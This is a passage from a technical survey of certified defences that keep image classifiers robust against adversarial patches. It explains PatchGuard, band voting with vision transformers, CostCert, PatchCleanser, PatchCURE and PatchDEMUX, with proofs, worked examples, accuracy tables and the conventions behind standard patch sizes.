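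Clipped BagNet does this in the simplest way, by keeping every feature's score within a fixed range. PatchGuard instead removes suspicious evidence. For each label, it finds the window of features with the most evidence for that label, deletes it, and adds up the rest. The window is as large as the region of features that a patch of the declared size can affect. PatchGuard then predicts the label with the highest remaining total.

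PatchGuard's proof limits how much evidence for a wrong label can remain after deletion. Let $t$ be the evidence for some wrong label outside the patch's window, and suppose the attacker adds evidence $e$ for that label inside the window. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence for the label, which must contain at least $e$, so at most $t + e - e = t$ remains, however large $e$ is. Negative evidence counts as zero, so the attacker cannot use it to lower the totals. The correct label can lose its evidence in both the patch's window and a second window that PatchGuard deletes. PatchGuard certifies the image if the correct label's remaining evidence still exceeds $t$ for every wrong label and every patch position.

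Suppose there are six features in a row, each with 3 points of evidence for the correct label and 1 point for a wrong one, and that a patch can reach two neighbouring features. After the deletion, the wrong label has at most 4 points. The patch may remove the correct label's evidence from two features and the deletion may remove it from two more, but the remaining two still give it 6 points, so the prediction is safe.

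On ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 26.0% for PatchGuard, 14.0% for band voting and 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Clean accuracies were 54.6%, 44.4% and 49.5%, respectively. Unlike band voting, PatchGuard requires the defender to fix the size of the deleted window before the system runs, and its guarantee no longer holds if the patch is even slightly too large for that window.

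### A tighter count

Requiring the winner to lead by $2\Delta$ is more cautious than necessary. It covers the worst case, in which every vote the patch can reach was originally for the winner. On a real image, some of those votes may already be for the rival, so the attacker gains less by controlling them.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, remove this slack by checking each patch position separately. They set aside the votes that a patch at that position could reach and count the rest. Label A keeps at least its untouched votes, $n_A^{\text{out}}$. Label B has at most its own untouched votes plus all the touched ones. If the patch touches $\Delta$ votes, A is safe at that position when

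$$n_A^{\text{out}} - n_B^{\text{out}} > \Delta.$$

In their example, a patch can reach three votes, and the correct label leads by 5 overall. The older rule requires a lead above 6, so it does not certify the prediction. But the correct label leads by 4 among the votes the patch cannot reach, so it still wins by 1 even if the attacker switches all three reachable votes to the rival.

Metzen and Yatsura's own defence, BagCert, combines this check with a network that has small receptive fields. Each feature casts a yes-or-no vote for each label, so no feature can outweigh the others, and the network is trained directly for a large lead. On ImageNet, with 32-by-32 patches on 224-by-224 images, the tighter count raised certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% with the same network. On CIFAR-10 the gain was about 3 points. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took about 7 minutes.

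### Why transformers improved band voting

Band voting works only as well as the network can recognise an object from a thin strip of it. In 2022, Salman, Jain and colleagues argued in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that convolutional networks are poorly suited to this. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer, so it has to process the large blank areas outside the band and needs many layers to connect distant parts of the band.

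A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and lets every square exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It can process any subset of the squares, so the defender can leave out the blank ones. A 224-by-224 image has 196 squares, but a 19-pixel band usually touches only 28 of them and never more than 42.

Salman and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's voting rule and changed the network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* and added their own modified transformer, ECViT. The table gives both sets of results on ImageNet for 32-by-32-pixel patches on 224-by-224-pixel images (2% of the area). ResNet-50 and ViT-S are similar in size, as are the larger networks in each set.

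| Tests by | Network | Band width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| | ViT-S (transformer) | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| | Wide ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 19 | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| | ViT-B (transformer) | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| | ViT-B (transformer) | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 19 | 62.0% | 23.5% |
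| | ViT-S (transformer) | 19 | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| | ResNeXt-101 (convolutional) | 19 | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| | ViT-B (transformer) | 19 | 66.9% | 28.7% |
| | ECViT-B (transformer) | 19 | 73.5% | 40.7% |
| | ECViT-B (transformer) | 37 | 78.6% | 41.7% |

In the tests by Salman and colleagues, transformers certified 10 to 13 percentage points more images than convolutional networks of similar size. Chen and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the small transformer, and their plain ViT-B did worse than ResNeXt-101. With the same band width, ResNet-50 scored 18.3% in one group's tests and 23.5% in the other's. Salman and colleagues say their ResNets beat Levine and Feizi's published results because they stopped training at a better moment. So transformers probably help, but the training recipe seems to matter about as much.

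ECViT's gains over a plain transformer come from changes to both training and the network. Chen and colleagues train the transformer to reconstruct hidden parts of the image while it learns to classify. They do this in three stages, because reconstructing a whole photograph from one band would be too hard as a first task. The transformer is first given about 60% of the image and has to reconstruct all of it. It is then given 30% and has to reconstruct 60%, and finally it is given a single band and has to reconstruct 30%. With 37-pixel bands, the plain ViT-B had a certified accuracy of 31.9%. Training with only the first stage raised this to 38.8%, and training with all three raised it to 41.7%.

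Wider bands require a bigger lead, because a patch touches more of them. With 37-pixel bands, a 32-by-32 patch touches 68 bands, so the winner must lead by more than 136 votes instead of 100. But each band also shows more of the object, so the network classifies more bands correctly. In these tests the two effects roughly cancelled out, and certified accuracy barely fell while clean accuracy rose by 4 or 5 points. With 37-pixel bands, ViT-B's clean accuracy was within 3 points of the 76.1% scored by an undefended ResNet-50.

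Leaving out the blank squares also saves time. A batch of 1,024 images took 150 seconds with ResNet-50 and 14 seconds with ViT-S. Salman and colleagues saved more time by using only every tenth band, which cut ViT-B's time from 31.5 seconds to 3.2 and lowered its certified accuracy only slightly, from 38.3% to 36.9%. Certified accuracy was also 36.9% for 23-by-23 patches, which cover 1% of the image. Rounding would explain the match. With bands 10 pixels apart, the formula gives 41/10 for the smaller patch, which rounds up to 5 touched bands, and 50/10 for the larger one, which is exactly 5.

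ViP, a 2022 defence by Li, Zhang and Xie, also uses vision transformers, and offers both certified recovery and certified detection.

### Keeping the right label in the top k

Some systems show the user several labels. A shopping app that identifies a product from a photograph, for example, may list five candidates, and it remains useful if the right one is among them. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) presents CostCert, a certification method for this case, which proves that the correct label stays among the $k$ labels with the most votes.

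Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard already offered such a guarantee, but they compare the correct label with one rival label at a time. They check whether each rival could overtake the correct label if the attacker gave it every vote the patch touches, then count the rivals that could. This greatly overstates the threat, because the attacker can't give the same vote to two rivals. With 1,000 classes and $\Delta$ votes touched by the patch, the comparison in effect allows the attacker $999\Delta$ votes.

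CostCert counts the attacker's votes once. For each patch position, it removes the touched votes and ranks the labels by what is left. To push the correct label out of the top $k$, the attacker has to bring at least $k$ rivals level with it. The cheapest way is to choose the $k$ rivals with the most untouched votes, $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and top each of them up to the correct label's untouched count, $v_0$. This costs

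$$C_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max(0,\; v_0 - v_j)$$

votes. If $C_k$ is greater than $\Delta$ at every position, the attacker cannot afford it and the correct label stays in the top $k$. The method counts a tie as a loss for the correct label, so the guarantee holds under any tie rule.

In the paper's example, 17 views give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat", and a patch can touch at most 3 views. If all 3 had voted for "panda", the untouched views give 6, 4 and 4 votes. The older method considers each rival separately, so "dog" could reach 4 + 3 = 7 votes and so could "cat". Both totals exceed 6, so the method can only guarantee that "panda" is in the top three, which is always true with three labels. But the attacker would need 2 + 2 = 4 votes to lift both rivals to 6, and has only 3. "Panda" is therefore certain to stay in the top two with the patch at this position, and CostCert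 gives the certificate after checking the other positions.

For $k = 1$ there is only one rival to lift, and the condition becomes Metzen and Yatsura's: the untouched lead must exceed $\Delta$. CostCert therefore brings no gain for a system that acts on a single label, such as a car reading a road sign. Its advantage grows with $k$. Zhou and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with ViT-B, 19-pixel bands and 32-by-32 patches on 224-by-224 images:

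| Certified accuracy | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival at a time | 41.0% | 47.2% | 52.1% |
| One rival at a time, with PatchGuard's deletion step | 43.5% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| CostCert | 41.0% | 52.8% | 66.4% |

The deletion step helps most for a single label, but it also removes real evidence from unpatched images, which lowered top-5 clean accuracy from 87.7% to 85.1%. CostCert changes only the proof, not the classifier. Once the votes had been collected, the proof took about 17 minutes for the whole ImageNet validation set.

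The two methods differ most when the patch is large. Zhou and colleagues describe a photograph of a boathouse that the network labels correctly in all 224 bands. A 96-by-96 patch, 18% of the image, can touch 114 of them, leaving 110 votes for "boathouse". No top-1 certificate is possible, because the attacker controls more votes than remain. The older method compares "boathouse" with each of the 999 other labels separately, and any of them could reach 114 votes, so it can prove only that "boathouse" is somewhere in the list of 1,000. But lifting two rivals to 110 votes each would take 220 votes, more than the 114 available, so CostCert proves that "boathouse" stays in the top two.

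## How can masking parts of an image prove a prediction safe?

Masking defences hide one block of the image and leave the rest visible, whereas band voting hides everything except one band. An ordinary classifier can usually still recognise an image with one block hidden. If the block covers the whole patch, the attacker can't influence the prediction. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence tries masks in many positions and then has to decide which predictions to trust.

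### Detection with one mask

Minority Reports, the 2020 defence by McCoyd and colleagues, uses masks to detect patches. Later papers often use a simplified version, in which the defender chooses a set of masks, called a covering mask set, such that every allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one mask. The system classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label; otherwise it raises an alarm.

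To see why this works, write $x_m$ for the image $x$ with mask $m$ applied. Suppose a clean image $x$ gets its correct label $y$ under every mask, and an attacker then adds a patch, which turns $x$ into $x'$. Some mask $m^*$ covers the whole patch. The two images differ only under that mask, so they become identical once the mask is on:

$$x'_{m^*} = x_{m^*}, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad f(x'_{m^*}) = f(x_{m^*}) = y.$$

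So the correct label $y$ is always among the answers for the patched image. A wrong label can't go undetected, because the answers can only all agree on $y$, and any disagreement sets off the alarm.

A clean image gets the right label $y$ with no false alarm if the classifier labels every masked version $y$. The same condition certifies the image, so clean accuracy and certified accuracy are equal when false alarms count as errors. Both were 74.3% when Xiang and colleagues tested a vision transformer on ImageNet, with 32-by-32 patches on 224-by-224 images (2% of the area). Without a defence, the same network labelled 84.8% of the images correctly, so the rule lowers accuracy on unattacked images by about ten percentage points.

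McCoyd and colleagues wanted fewer false alarms, so their original rule tolerates some disagreement among predictions. For a declared patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a 28-by-28 image (3% of the area), they slide a 7-by-7 mask across the image one pixel at a time, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 predictions. Because the mask is two pixels wider than the patch, there should be a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring mask positions that each cover the whole patch. Each 3-by-3 block votes for a label if the network's average confidence in that label, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold such as 90%. Otherwise it abstains. The alarm goes off only if two different labels receive votes, so a few scattered errors do not trigger it.

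Abstentions make the proof harder because, if the one block that the patch cannot influence abstains, the attacker may be able to turn every other vote to the same wrong label without raising an alarm. An image therefore gets a certificate only if every block votes for the correct label. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more abstentions. On CIFAR-10, with 5-by-5 patches on 32-by-32 images (2.4%), one setting gave 78.8% clean accuracy and 77.6% certified accuracy, while another gave 92.4% and 43.8%. McCoyd and colleagues compare these figures with the 30.3% that interval bounds had certified, but the comparison favours their defence, because interval bounds guarantee the correct label rather than just an alarm.

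The original argument also seems to have a gap at the image border. A patch in the corner lies inside only one of the 484 masks, not nine, because no mask extends past the edge. Only 400 of the 576 possible positions for a 5-by-5 patch on a 28-by-28 image are covered by nine masks. Letting masks hang over the edge would fix this. The simplified rule doesn't have the problem because it needs only one mask to cover the patch.

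Several later detectors build on the same idea. PatchGuard++ (2021) masks the network's features instead of the image's pixels, ScaleCert (2021) checks a small set of important neurons for traces of a patch, and PatchCensor applies the agreement test to vision transformers. HiCert, whose false alarms came up earlier, is a more recent example. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists certified accuracies on ImageNet for 32-by-32 patches: 49.8% for PatchGuard++, 55.4% for ScaleCert and 74.3% for the simplified rule with a vision transformer. But the simplified rule processed only 2.5 images a second, compared with 151 for PatchGuard++.

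### Recovery with two masks

To recover the correct label, a defence has to identify the prediction made with the patch masked. This is difficult because the attacker may control all the other predictions. A majority vote fails when most masks miss the patch. Choosing the prediction that differs from the rest also fails, because the attacker may be able to produce other outliers.

PatchCleanser, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, solves this with a second round of masks. It classifies the image under every mask in a covering set, and then leaves by one of three exits:

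1. If all the answers agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it notes the most common label and looks at each mask that gave a different one. It keeps that mask on, adds every mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classifies the image again each time. If all of these answers agree, it returns their label.
3. If no minority mask passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

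The second masks include the first mask, and applying it again doesn't change the masked image. So if the second-round predictions all agree, they match the label predicted with the first mask alone.

Suppose a picture of an otter carries a patch, and only A of the four masks A, B, C and D covers it. In the first round, A gives otter, B and C give seal, and D gives beaver. Seal is the most common label, so the system tests the two masks that gave other labels, starting with D. Adding A to D hides the patch and changes the label from beaver to otter, so the system rejects D. It then tests A. Since A already hides the patch, adding any second mask still gives otter, and the system returns otter.

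This is certain to work if the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, a condition that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. Write $x_{m,m'}$ for the image under masks $m$ and $m'$, and let $m^*$ be a mask that covers the patch. Any pair that includes $m^*$ removes the patch entirely, so

$$f(x'_{m^*,m}) = f(x_{m^*,m}) = y \quad\text{for every mask } m.$$

With $m = m^*$, this also says that the first-round answer under $m^*$ is $y$. None of the exits can then return a wrong label:

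- **All first-round answers agree.** The answer under $m^*$ is one of them, so they agree on $y$.
- **A minority mask passes the second round.** One of its second masks was $m^*$, and that pair gave $y$. The answers all agree, so the label is $y$.
- **No minority mask passes.** If the most common label were wrong, $m^*$ would be a minority mask. All its second-round answers would be $y$, so it would have passed. The most common label must therefore be $y$.

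The proof treats the network as a black box, so it works for any classifier, including those with large receptive fields. With 32-by-32 patches on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% with a vision transformer, 53.8% with ResMLP (a network built from fully connected layers) and 53.0% with a ResNet. The best band-voting result from 2022 was 41.7%. The defended transformer's clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the undefended network's.

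Recovery requires correct answers under every pair of masks, while detection requires them only under each mask on its own, so the simplified detector certifies more images (74.3% against PatchCleanser's 62.1%). But its clean accuracy is ten points lower. When Xiang and colleagues adjusted a Minority Reports detector to a clean accuracy of about 84%, close to PatchCleanser's, its certified accuracy fell to about 60%, no higher than PatchCleanser's despite the weaker guarantee.

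Images without a certificate still get a label, which may well be correct even under attack. Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, of which 63.6% had a certificate. PatchCleanser labelled 77.2% correctly when the attack tried one random position per image, and 69.9% when it tried ten positions and took twice as many steps. Xiang and colleagues had designed the patches against the undefended transformer, so an attack designed against PatchCleanser might have pushed accuracy closer to 63.6%.

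### How many masks, and how large

A mask exactly the size of a 32-by-32 patch would need 37,249 positions on a 224-by-224 image, which would make about 694 million pairs to check. PatchCleanser uses far fewer positions and enlarges the mask so that, wherever the patch is, at least one position covers it completely.

Along one axis, let the image be $n$ pixels wide, the declared patch $p$ pixels wide, and the number of masks $k$. The patch can start at $n-p+1$ different columns. Dividing these among the masks gives the step from one mask to the next:

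$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil.$$

A mask that starts at column $a$ has to cover every patch that starts between $a$ and $a+s-1$. The last of these patches ends at column $a+s+p-2$, so the mask's width must be

$$m = p+s-1.$$

A 32-pixel patch can start in any of 193 columns of a 224-pixel image. With 6 masks per axis, the step between masks is 193/6 rounded up, or 33 pixels, and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, where the last is moved back so that it ends at the image's edge. Using the same positions vertically gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks.

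The 36 masks make 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs, but the order of the two masks doesn't matter. That leaves 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs that repeat the same mask, so the certificate requires the right label on 666 distinct masked images. Each mask hides 8% of the picture, and two that don't overlap hide 16%.

The same formulas give the figures for other numbers of masks:

| Masks per axis | Step | Side of each mask | Masks in total | Distinct images to check | Most that two masks can hide |
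|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 pixels | 128 pixels | 4 | 10 | 63% |
| 3 | 65 pixels | 96 pixels | 9 | 45 | 37% |
| 4 | 49 pixels | 80 pixels | 16 | 136 | 26% |
| 6 | 33 pixels | 64 pixels | 36 | 666 | 16% |

With only 4 masks, the network may have to recognise the object when more than half of the picture is missing. The transformer's certified accuracy was 44.3% with 4 masks and 62.2% with 36 on the same sample of 5,000 images, while clean accuracy hardly changed (82.7% and 83.8%). The gains from adding masks level off because a mask can never be smaller than the patch. A larger declared patch makes every mask larger and lowers certified accuracy.

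Xiang and colleagues measured running times on one graphics card, one image at a time. The undefended transformer took 16.7 milliseconds. PatchCleanser took 78.8 milliseconds with 4 masks and 672.4 with 36. The longer time is about that of 40 runs of the network, so the typical clean image needs little more than the 36 runs of the first round. The defender checks all 666 masked images only when measuring certified accuracy on a test set.

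An attacked image can take much longer to classify. A patch that makes many first-round predictions disagree triggers many second rounds, and in the worst case the system must classify all 666 images. At 16.7 milliseconds each, that would take about 11 seconds, which could itself be a problem for a moving car.

Xiang and colleagues offer a faster alternative for the second round. It takes two masks that gave different labels, the current candidate and a challenger, and applies both to the image. If the new label matches the challenger's, the candidate is eliminated; otherwise, the challenger is. The mask over the patch is never eliminated on a certified image, because any pair that includes it gives the correct label. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks require at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs. Certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is a little lower, because a wrong minority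 label can survive these comparisons more easily than it can pass a full second round.

### Training a network to cope with masks

A single wrong answer among the 666 loses the certificate, so certification depends heavily on how well the network tolerates masks. Xiang and colleagues trained their networks on images with two 128-by-128 blocks hidden at random, a technique called Cutout. The effect varied by network and dataset. On ImageNet, with 32-by-32 patches, Cutout raised certified accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1% for the transformer and from 41.6% to 53.0% for the ResNet.

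Cutout training helped most on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 5-by-5 patches on 32-by-32 images (2.4% of the area). PatchCleanser with an ordinary ResNet classified 96.6% of the clean digits correctly but certified only 0.9% of them. After Cutout training, it certified 65.3%. Hiding part of a digit can make it look like another one, which may be why PatchCleanser certified so few images without Cutout training.

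Training cannot help when the masks hide the whole object. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. It also varied by class, with 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs and 4% for the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed.

Random blocks are also inefficient training for a test that depends on the worst pair of masks. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained on the hardest masks they could find for each image. A full search would take 666 runs of the network per training image, while their method, Greedy Cutout, takes 71. It finds the single mask that causes the largest error, keeps it in place, and then looks for the worst second mask among the other 35.

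A two-stage search reduced this to 26. For a declared patch of 39 by 39 pixels (3% of the image area), it uses 9 large masks with sides of 100 pixels and 36 small masks with sides of 69 pixels. Four small masks exactly cover each large one. The search finds the worst large mask and then tries only the four small masks inside it.

The table shows certified accuracy on 224-by-224 ImageNet images with 36 masks:

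| Network | Declared patch | Random Cutout | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 1% of the area (about 22 by 22) | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| Vision transformer | 2% (about 32 by 32) | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Vision transformer | 3% (about 39 by 39) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| ResNet | 2% (about 32 by 32) | 54.3% | 58.9% |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) | 2% (about 32 by 32) | 58.3% | 61.8% |

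The transformer's gain increased with patch size, but the transformer also lost a little over one point of clean accuracy at every size. For the smallest patch, this loss was larger than the gain.

Saha and colleagues also tried training with masks that hid the parts of the image that most influenced the network's answer, which they located with a standard visualisation method. With 9 masks and 3% patches, a ResNet trained this way reached a certified accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 45.1% for random masks from the same sets and 51.2% for Greedy Cutout. They suggest that the masks' long straight edges can also mislead the network, so hiding the most important region is not always the hardest case. Searching all pairs from the set of 9, instead of searching greedily, raised the accuracy only slightly, to 51.6%.

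### Reusing part of the computation

PatchCleanser runs the whole network for every mask, while PatchGuard runs it once but is less accurate. PatchCURE combines the two by splitting a network at a chosen layer and restricting the receptive fields only in the first part. It runs that part once, masks the resulting grid of features instead of the image, and then runs only the second part for each mask.

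The restriction means that a patch can affect only a limited block of features, as in PatchGuard. PatchCURE chooses masks that cover this block, so the PatchCleanser proof applies to the grid of features.

Xiang and colleagues built the first part from ViT-B, which has a grid of 14 by 14 squares and 12 layers in which they exchange information. In the restricted layers, a square exchanges information only within its group. The groups are either blocks of 2 by 2 squares, single columns of 14 squares, or double columns. The table gives results on ImageNet for 32-by-32 patches:

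| Defence | Groups | Restricted layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83.7% | – | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE | double columns | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE | single columns | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE | 2-by-2 blocks | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE | double columns | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE | double columns | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
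| PatchCURE | double columns | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | – | – | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | – | – | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

(PatchCleanser's scores here are slightly below the original ones because these networks had no extra training data.)

With all 12 layers restricted, PatchCURE has to repeat only a final averaging step and a simple classifier, so it runs almost as fast as the undefended network. This is its clearest success, since PatchGuard certifies only 26.0% at similar speeds.

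Results in the middle of the range are less impressive. Lifting the restriction from all 12 layers makes the double-column version almost ten times slower but raises certified accuracy by less than four points. PatchCleanser's fast setting reaches 55.1% certified accuracy at 12.5 images a second, well above the accuracy of any double-column version.

The shape of the groups probably explains this. A 32-by-32 patch can touch two of the seven double columns, so a mask has to remove at least 29% of the features. The patch can touch 3 of 14 single columns, or 21%, and only 4 of 49 2-by-2 blocks, or 8%. When no layers are restricted, certified accuracy rises as this share falls, from 47.8% with double columns to 53.8% with single columns and 61.6% with 2-by-2 blocks. But the 2-by-2 version without restricted layers processes only 2.0 images a second, the same as PatchCleanser.

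Masking features also works for detection. With the one-mask rule and double columns in all 12 layers, PatchCURE certified 64.7% of the images at 197 images a second. It certified about ten percentage points fewer than the rule applied to the whole image, but ran nearly 80 times faster.

### Images with several labels

Some classifiers report several objects in one image, such as a dog, a bicycle and people in a street photograph. An attacker can try to make such a classifier miss objects that are there or report ones that are not. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and protects each answer with a single-label defence, in practice PatchCleanser.

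For every label, the certification procedure checks whether the correct yes or no holds under all pairs of masks. Let $T$ be the number of objects in the image with a proven "yes", $M$ the number without one, and $F$ the number of absent labels without a proven "no". In the worst case, the system misses all $M$ objects and reports all $F$ absent ones. This gives guaranteed minimum values for recall, the share of real objects that the system reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are right:

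$$\text{certified recall} = \frac{T}{T+M}, \qquad \text{certified precision} = \frac{T}{T+F}.$$

These bounds are looser than necessary when the attacker has only one patch. Suppose the dog and bicycle labels are vulnerable only to a patch at the bottom left, and the people label only to a patch near the top. None of the three is certified for every patch position, so certified recall is 0. A single patch cannot be in both places, so the classifier must still predict at least one of the three labels, and recall is at least 1/3.

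*PatchDEMUX* makes this precise by using the fact that the PatchCleanser proof relies only on mask pairs that include the mask over the patch. If every pair that includes a given mask gives the right answer, the label is safe from any patch under that mask, even if other pairs fail. The procedure records which masks leave each object vulnerable, then finds the largest number of objects that any single mask leaves vulnerable. An attacker can hide at most that many objects, and the same count for absent labels limits how many the attacker can add.

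The main test used about 41,000 photographs from MS-COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, at 384 by 384 pixels, with patches covering about 2% of the area (roughly 54 by 54 pixels). The score was average precision over recall levels from 25% upwards. The undefended transformer scored 91.1% on clean images and the defended one 85.3%. Its certified score was 41.8% with the basic count and 44.9% with the location-aware one. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, the defended network scored 92.6% on clean images and had a certified score of 56.0%.

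Part of the difficulty is that MS-COCO has many small objects, and a mask designed for a 54-pixel patch can easily hide one completely.

Checking 80 labels doesn't take 80 times the computation, because each run of the network predicts all of them at once. But more labels make it more likely that the masked predictions for at least one will disagree in the first round, which triggers a second. With 36 masks, the median time per image was 5.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds when the system protected a single label and 0.03 seconds for the undefended network. Using 16 masks cut the time to 1.9 seconds. In a test on networks without mask training, the same reduction in masks lowered average precision by at most two points.

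## Which patch sizes and image resolutions do published evaluations use?

Most of the ImageNet scores quoted so far are for 32-by-32-pixel patches on 224-by-224 images, and most of the CIFAR-10 scores are for 5-by-5 patches on 32-by-32 images. Researchers have kept to these sizes since 2020, mainly so that they can compare new defences with old ones. The table lists the sizes, as side lengths in pixels, used for the main published scores of thirteen certified defences. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these, a faster defence related to PatchCleanser that uses one round of masks instead of two.

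| Defence | Dataset | Original image | Network input | Patch side | Patch area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (2020) | MNIST | 28 | 28 | 2, 5 | 0.5%, 3.2% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 32 | 2, 5 | 0.4%, 2.4% |
| Band voting (2020) | MNIST | 28 | 28 | 5 | 3.2% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 32 | 5 | 2.4% |
| | ImageNet | varies | 299 | 42 | 2.0% |
| Clipped BagNet (2020) | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 22, 32, 39 | 1%, 2%, 3% |
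| PatchGuard (2020) | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 22, 32, 39 | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| BagCert (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 32 | 2, 5 | 0.4%, 2.4% |
| | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 32 | 2.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 224 | 14, 35 | 0.4%, 2.4% |
| | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 22, 32, 39 | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| Smoothed ViT (2022) | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 23, 32 | 1.1%, 2.0% |
| ViP (2022) | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 32 | 2.0% |
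| PatchCURE (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 224 | 32 | 2.0% |
| | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 32 | 2.0% |
| CostCert (2025) | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 32 | 2.0% |
| HiCert (2025) | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 32 | 2.0% |
| CertMask (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 224 | 14, 35 | 0.4%, 2.4% |
| | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 22, 32, 39 | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| MRCert (2026) | ImageNet | varies | 224 | 32 | 2.0% |

The sizes for Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard come from Xiang and colleagues' comparison of both with PatchCleanser. The size for ViP comes from a similar comparison with PatchCURE, also by Xiang and colleagues. Where a paper gives only a percentage, the table shows the nearest side length.

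### From side length to area

A square patch $p$ pixels wide on a square image $n$ pixels wide covers a share $a$ of the area, where

$$a = \left(\frac{p}{n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p = n\sqrt{a}.$$

Doubling the side of a square patch quadruples its area. A 112-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image is half as wide as the image and covers a quarter of it.

| Patch area | Side at 32 | Side at 224 | Side at 299 | Side at 384 |
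|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 | 22 | 30 | 38 |
| 2% | 4.5 | 32 | 42 | 54 |
| 3% | 5.5 | 39 | 52 | 67 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 71 | 95 | 121 |
| 25% | 16 | 112 | 150 | 192 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 158 | 211 | 272 |

Small patches are wider than their area percentages suggest. A patch covering 2% of the image is 14% as wide as the image, and band voting depends on width rather than area. The three ImageNet sizes are also closer together than their percentages suggest, because tripling the area from 1% to 3% adds only 17 pixels to the side.

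The same patch covers a different share of the image at different resolutions. A 5-by-5-pixel patch covers 3.2% of an MNIST image, 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.05% of a 224-by-224 image. Chiang and colleagues mention an older defence tested on VGG19 with 42-by-42 patches, which they say cover 2% of the image. That is correct for a 299-by-299 image, but VGG19 usually takes 224-by-224 images, and the patch would cover 3.5% of those.

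### Two by two and five by five

The CIFAR-10 sizes come from Chiang and colleagues, who certified small networks against patches of 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels. They didn't justify either size beyond remarking that a model should still classify correctly if the patch is small and leaves most of the main object visible. They also certified against a 4-by-4 patch, but only in a side test on patch shapes, and later papers did not adopt that size.

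Long training times may explain why so few patch sizes were tested. A defence based on interval bounds needs a separate training run for each size, and the best CIFAR-10 networks took 22.4 hours to train for 2-by-2 patches and 15.4 hours for 5-by-5 patches.

Researchers quickly settled on conventional patch sizes. McCoyd and colleagues used 5-by-5 patches in 2020, and Levine and Feizi already called that size "standard" the same year. In 2021, Xiang and colleagues said the patch sizes in their PatchCleanser tests followed "prior works". Lyu and colleagues chose theirs "based on patch sizes commonly adopted in prior works", citing Chiang and colleagues and PatchCleanser.

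### One, two and three per cent

The 2% patch size began with the 2018 attack by Karmon and colleagues, who placed 42 by 42 pixel squares on 299 by 299 pixel images. Developers of early defences without proofs of robustness tested against patches of that size. Chiang and colleagues then broke those defences with square patches 42, 52 and 60 pixels wide, which cover almost exactly 2%, 3% and 4% of a 299 by 299 pixel image.

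Levine and Feizi then chose a patch size of 42 pixels for the first certified results on ImageNet, which allowed a direct comparison with Local Gradients Smoothing. Their band voting certified 13.9% of the images, about the same as the 14% accuracy that Local Gradients Smoothing kept under the attack by Chiang and colleagues.

Metzen and Yatsura built BagCert for 224-pixel images and wanted results comparable with those for band voting, which used a 42-pixel patch on 299-pixel images. They chose a 32-pixel patch because it covers about the same share of the image, 2.04% compared with 1.97% for band voting.

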